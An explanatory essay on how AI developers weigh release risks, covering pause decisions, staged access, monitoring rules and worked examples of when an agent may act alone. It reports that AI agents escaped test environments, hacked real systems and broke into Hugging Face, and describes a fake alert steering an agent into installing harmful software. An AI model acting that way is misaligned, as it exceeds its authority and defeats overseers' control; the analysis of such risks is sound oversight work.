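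Limiting risk without weighing the benefits of release is easier to defend for severe harms than for ordinary tasks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Having a better model a few months earlier would rarely do enough good to match that.

Both companies place the burden of proof on the developer, but for now each decides for itself how much proof is enough. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that its model won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the company's own argument is strong enough. Outside reviewers must examine some of the company's reports, and they can criticise a decision but not block it. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments.

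### What rivals have already released

OpenAI compares how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon with how much the tools available in 2021 would help. A new model therefore isn't exempt from the rules just because last year's models were already dangerous. But both companies allow for *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

This comparison has to leave out the benefits that would happen anyway, as well as the harms. Suppose a model would do $900 million of good and $1.2 billion of expected harm if nothing like it existed, so its developer should hold it back. If a rival already offers a similar model, perhaps nine tenths of both would happen anyway. That leaves $90 million of good and $120 million of harm, so releasing the model is still a mistake. But a developer that compared the remaining $120 million of harm with the full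 $900 million of benefit would release it.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against this error. If the company relies on an argument about marginal risk, it must also analyse the benefits of going ahead. If that argument plays a major role, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. But the company may count its own ability to contribute to safety research as a benefit, which outsiders would find hard to check.

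OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. If it does, it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition is useful because two companies that both followed it couldn't keep citing each other as a reason to weaken their safeguards.

Under its original policy, Anthropic would decide whether to pause without regard to its rivals. The policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research. A delay by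 the leader can prevent harm for as long as the lead lasts, but may prevent very little if several competitors are level.

### Giving dangerous skills to defenders first

Under *staged access*, a developer can release a model with dangerous cyber skills first to people who will use it for defence, such as security teams at hospitals and software companies. Other users get it later, or with those skills blocked. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its *classifiers*, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and OpenAI's framework accepts careful selection of users as a possible safeguard.

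Anthropic's (2026) policy history includes an October 2024 plan to judge partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use of the model would be. Trustworthiness corresponds to p, here the probability that a user is honest, and the benefit of the use corresponds to B.

Suppose helping an attacker does $1 million of harm. If an ordinary user would gain $10,000 from unrestricted help with security work, the developer should be at least 99% sure the user is honest before helping. A hospital's security team might gain $200,000, so 83% is enough. If 95% of the people who ask are honest, the developer should help the hospital but not the ordinary user, even though misuse would be equally bad in both cases. The developer still has to check who is asking, or attackers would claim to work for hospitals.

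Giving defenders a head start can also make a later release safer. If defenders fix the flaws behind 90% of the possible damage, H falls to $100,000 and the threshold for ordinary users falls from 99% to 91%, which is low enough for them to have the model too.

Some defenders will miss out at first. A village clinic with no security staff may never apply for early access. If it uses the same software as a large hospital, it can benefit from the hospital's discoveries, but only if it installs the updates.

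### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Staged access still requires classifiers that can stop everyone else from misusing the model. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its classifiers were not good enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January.

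Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that all current Claude models remain available, so existing customers lose nothing they already have. The only benefit missed during the pause is the improvement the new models would have offered over the current ones.

Suppose a new model would be worth $100 million a week more than the old one, so a six-week pause to improve its classifiers would cost $600 million. The pause would be worthwhile if better classifiers cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, because that would prevent $800 million of expected harm. It would not be worthwhile if the chance were already 0.2% and fell only to 0.1%, because that would prevent $100 million. Doubling both the weekly benefit and the size of the disaster would not change either answer.

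Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers build and test their models. This is the best argument for a temporary pause, since developers can use the extra time to make the later release safer. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

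OpenAI slowed its model training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that its new model Astra might have Critical cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it collected more evidence about how its models behave.

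In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The 2025 framework had required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Even OpenAI's strictest rule therefore requires better protection rather than imposing a permanent ban.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. It can stop an attack that takes hours, but it may act too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

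### A threshold that never falls

For actions that happen too fast to stop, a company has to decide beforehand what its agent may do. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) call the set of actions an agent may take alone its *delegation envelope*. An action belongs in the envelope if the agent has probably understood the task, used permitted evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. The probability that all four are true must be at least α(R), a threshold that never falls as the action's severity, R, rises.

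In one example, an agent rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise it must ask someone.

The threshold can stay the same as severity rises, so the rule is compatible with scale invariance. But it can't fall, however large the benefit. If the employee needs a flight that costs $900 more to save a $1 million contract, and nobody is awake to approve it, the agent can't book the flight and the contract is lost.

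Armesto and Kolb could reply that their threshold limits what an agent is authorized to do, even when exceeding it would turn out well. A junior clerk isn't allowed to sign a deal for the company just because it is a bargain. This is a good reason for an agent to respect its limits, but it doesn't settle where the company should set them. The company could decide in advance that the agent may spend up to $2,000 more on trips that a manager has marked as urgent. The agent would then save the contract without exceeding its authority.

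A company can also tell its agent to fail a task if the only way to complete it is to break a rule. Recent incidents strongly support this. Johnson reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. An agent that may break a rule whenever the benefit seems large enough could do the same. But the stricter instruction also means missing the benefit of breaking a rule in an emergency that the company forgot to plan for.

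### Actions that are too late to review

Many rules for agents also require more oversight of actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from its own models separately. Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that neither detecting irreversible harm nor being able to reverse other actions can replace preventing it. Prevention could mean giving an agent no access to backups, so that it can't delete them. They add that completely removing a dangerous ability works against any future attacker, while detection has to keep improving as attackers do.

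The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the irreversible action in time. That is true of an instant deletion, but not of one the system delays by a day. The proof also covers only the harm from acting, and not the harm when an agent that isn't allowed to shut down a server can't do so to stop an intruder.

### A refund, a deletion and a patch

Suppose an online shop has a severity-only rule. Its agent may act alone if a mistake could cost less than $1,000, and it needs approval for anything worse. The agent wants to do three things:

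- refund $40 to a customer whose parcel never arrived
- delete a database from the shop's live systems because it appears to be an unused copy
- install a security patch at 2 a.m., while attackers are exploiting the flaw and the engineer on call is asleep

The table uses invented figures. The review cost, k, covers staff time and delay. As before, acting alone is worth p × B − (1 − p) × H, and human review is worth q × B − (1 − q) × H − k.

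| | Refund | Deletion | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if right (B) | $40 | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Loss if wrong (H) | $40 | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Agent's chance of being right (p) | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of being right after review (q) | 97% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Staff time | $5 | $200 | $500 |
| Cost of delay | $1 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Confidence threshold, H / (B + H) | 50% | 99.96% | 17% |
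| Value if the agent acts alone | $36 | −$48,020 | $940,000 |
| Value with human review | $31.60 | −$3,202 | $837,500 |
| Severity-only rule | Act alone | Get approval | Get approval |
| Full calculation | Act alone | Don't delete | Act alone |

Both methods let the agent pay the refund. For the patch, the severity-only rule is too strict. The engineer's greater accuracy is worth 0.04 × $1.2 million, or $48,000, but waking the engineer and waiting costs $150,500. Requiring approval would lose the shop $102,500 on average.

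The same rule is too lenient for the deletion. The reviewer is right 99.9% of the time, but the threshold is 99.96%. An approved deletion would cost the shop $3,202 on average, so the shop should keep the database.

The shop could also make the deletion less dangerous with a backup. Suppose the backup costs $500 and limits the loss from a mistake to $50,000. The deletion would then be worth $980 if the agent acted alone and $1,248 with review, so the shop should make the backup and require approval.

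### If the agent is less reliable than it seems

The full calculation depends on p, which the shop may have overestimated. If the agent were right about patches only 85% of the time instead of 95%, acting alone would be worth $820,000, or $17,500 less than review. The shop would have made the wrong choice, but the loss would be small compared with the value of the patch. Acting alone is the better choice as long as the agent is right more than about 86% of the time.

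For refunds, the corresponding figure is 89.5%. If the agent were right only 85% of the time, letting it act alone would cost the shop $3.60 more per refund than review would.

The deletion leaves much less room for error in p. If the agent reports that it is 99.99% sure, the calculation values the deletion at about $1,500, so the shop lets the agent go ahead. But if the agent is really right 99% of the time, less than one percentage point lower, the shop loses $48,020 on average.

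The shop would need about 7,500 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent is reliable enough to delete databases like this one. About 21 would be enough for installing patches. The shop can therefore test whether its agent should install patches on its own, but it probably can't run enough trials to test this for deletions.

### Why a simple severity rule may still be better

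This uncertainty about p is one of the best arguments for severity-only rules. A company often knows how much damage a tool could do long before it knows how often its agent will misuse it. It can look up how much money an account holds or which services use a database, but to estimate p it needs a record of similar cases, which it may not have for new or rare actions.

A severity-only rule can also be harder to game. An attacker who wants the shop's agent to install harmful software could send a fake security alert that calls the software an urgent patch. Under the full calculation, the alert makes the patch seem more beneficial and delay seem more harmful, so the agent is more likely to act alone. The alert doesn't change the result under the severity-only rule, which depends only on how much damage a bad patch could do. Employees who dislike waiting for approval could also exaggerate the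 benefits.

People can also game severity by splitting a large action into small ones. An agent that may refund $40 without approval could pay out $10,000 in 250 separate refunds. Armesto and Kolb would therefore limit whole sequences of actions as well as each step. They also point out that an employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment.

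Suppose 2% of urgent alerts are fake, installing the attacker's software would cost the shop $10 million, and the engineer would always spot a fake. Letting the agent act alone then adds an expected loss of $200,000 per alert. That is more than the $102,500 saved by avoiding the delay, so the severity-only rule is better in this case.

Now suppose the agent may install only patches digitally signed by the software maker, and that this reduces the share of fakes to 0.1%. The expected loss from fakes falls to $10,000, and acting alone is again the better choice, by about $92,500. So the shop could keep its severity-only rule for most actions and add an exception for signed patches at night. Someone should work out that exception in advance, because the models in the earlier experiments adjusted too little, or not at all, when the consequences of an error changed.
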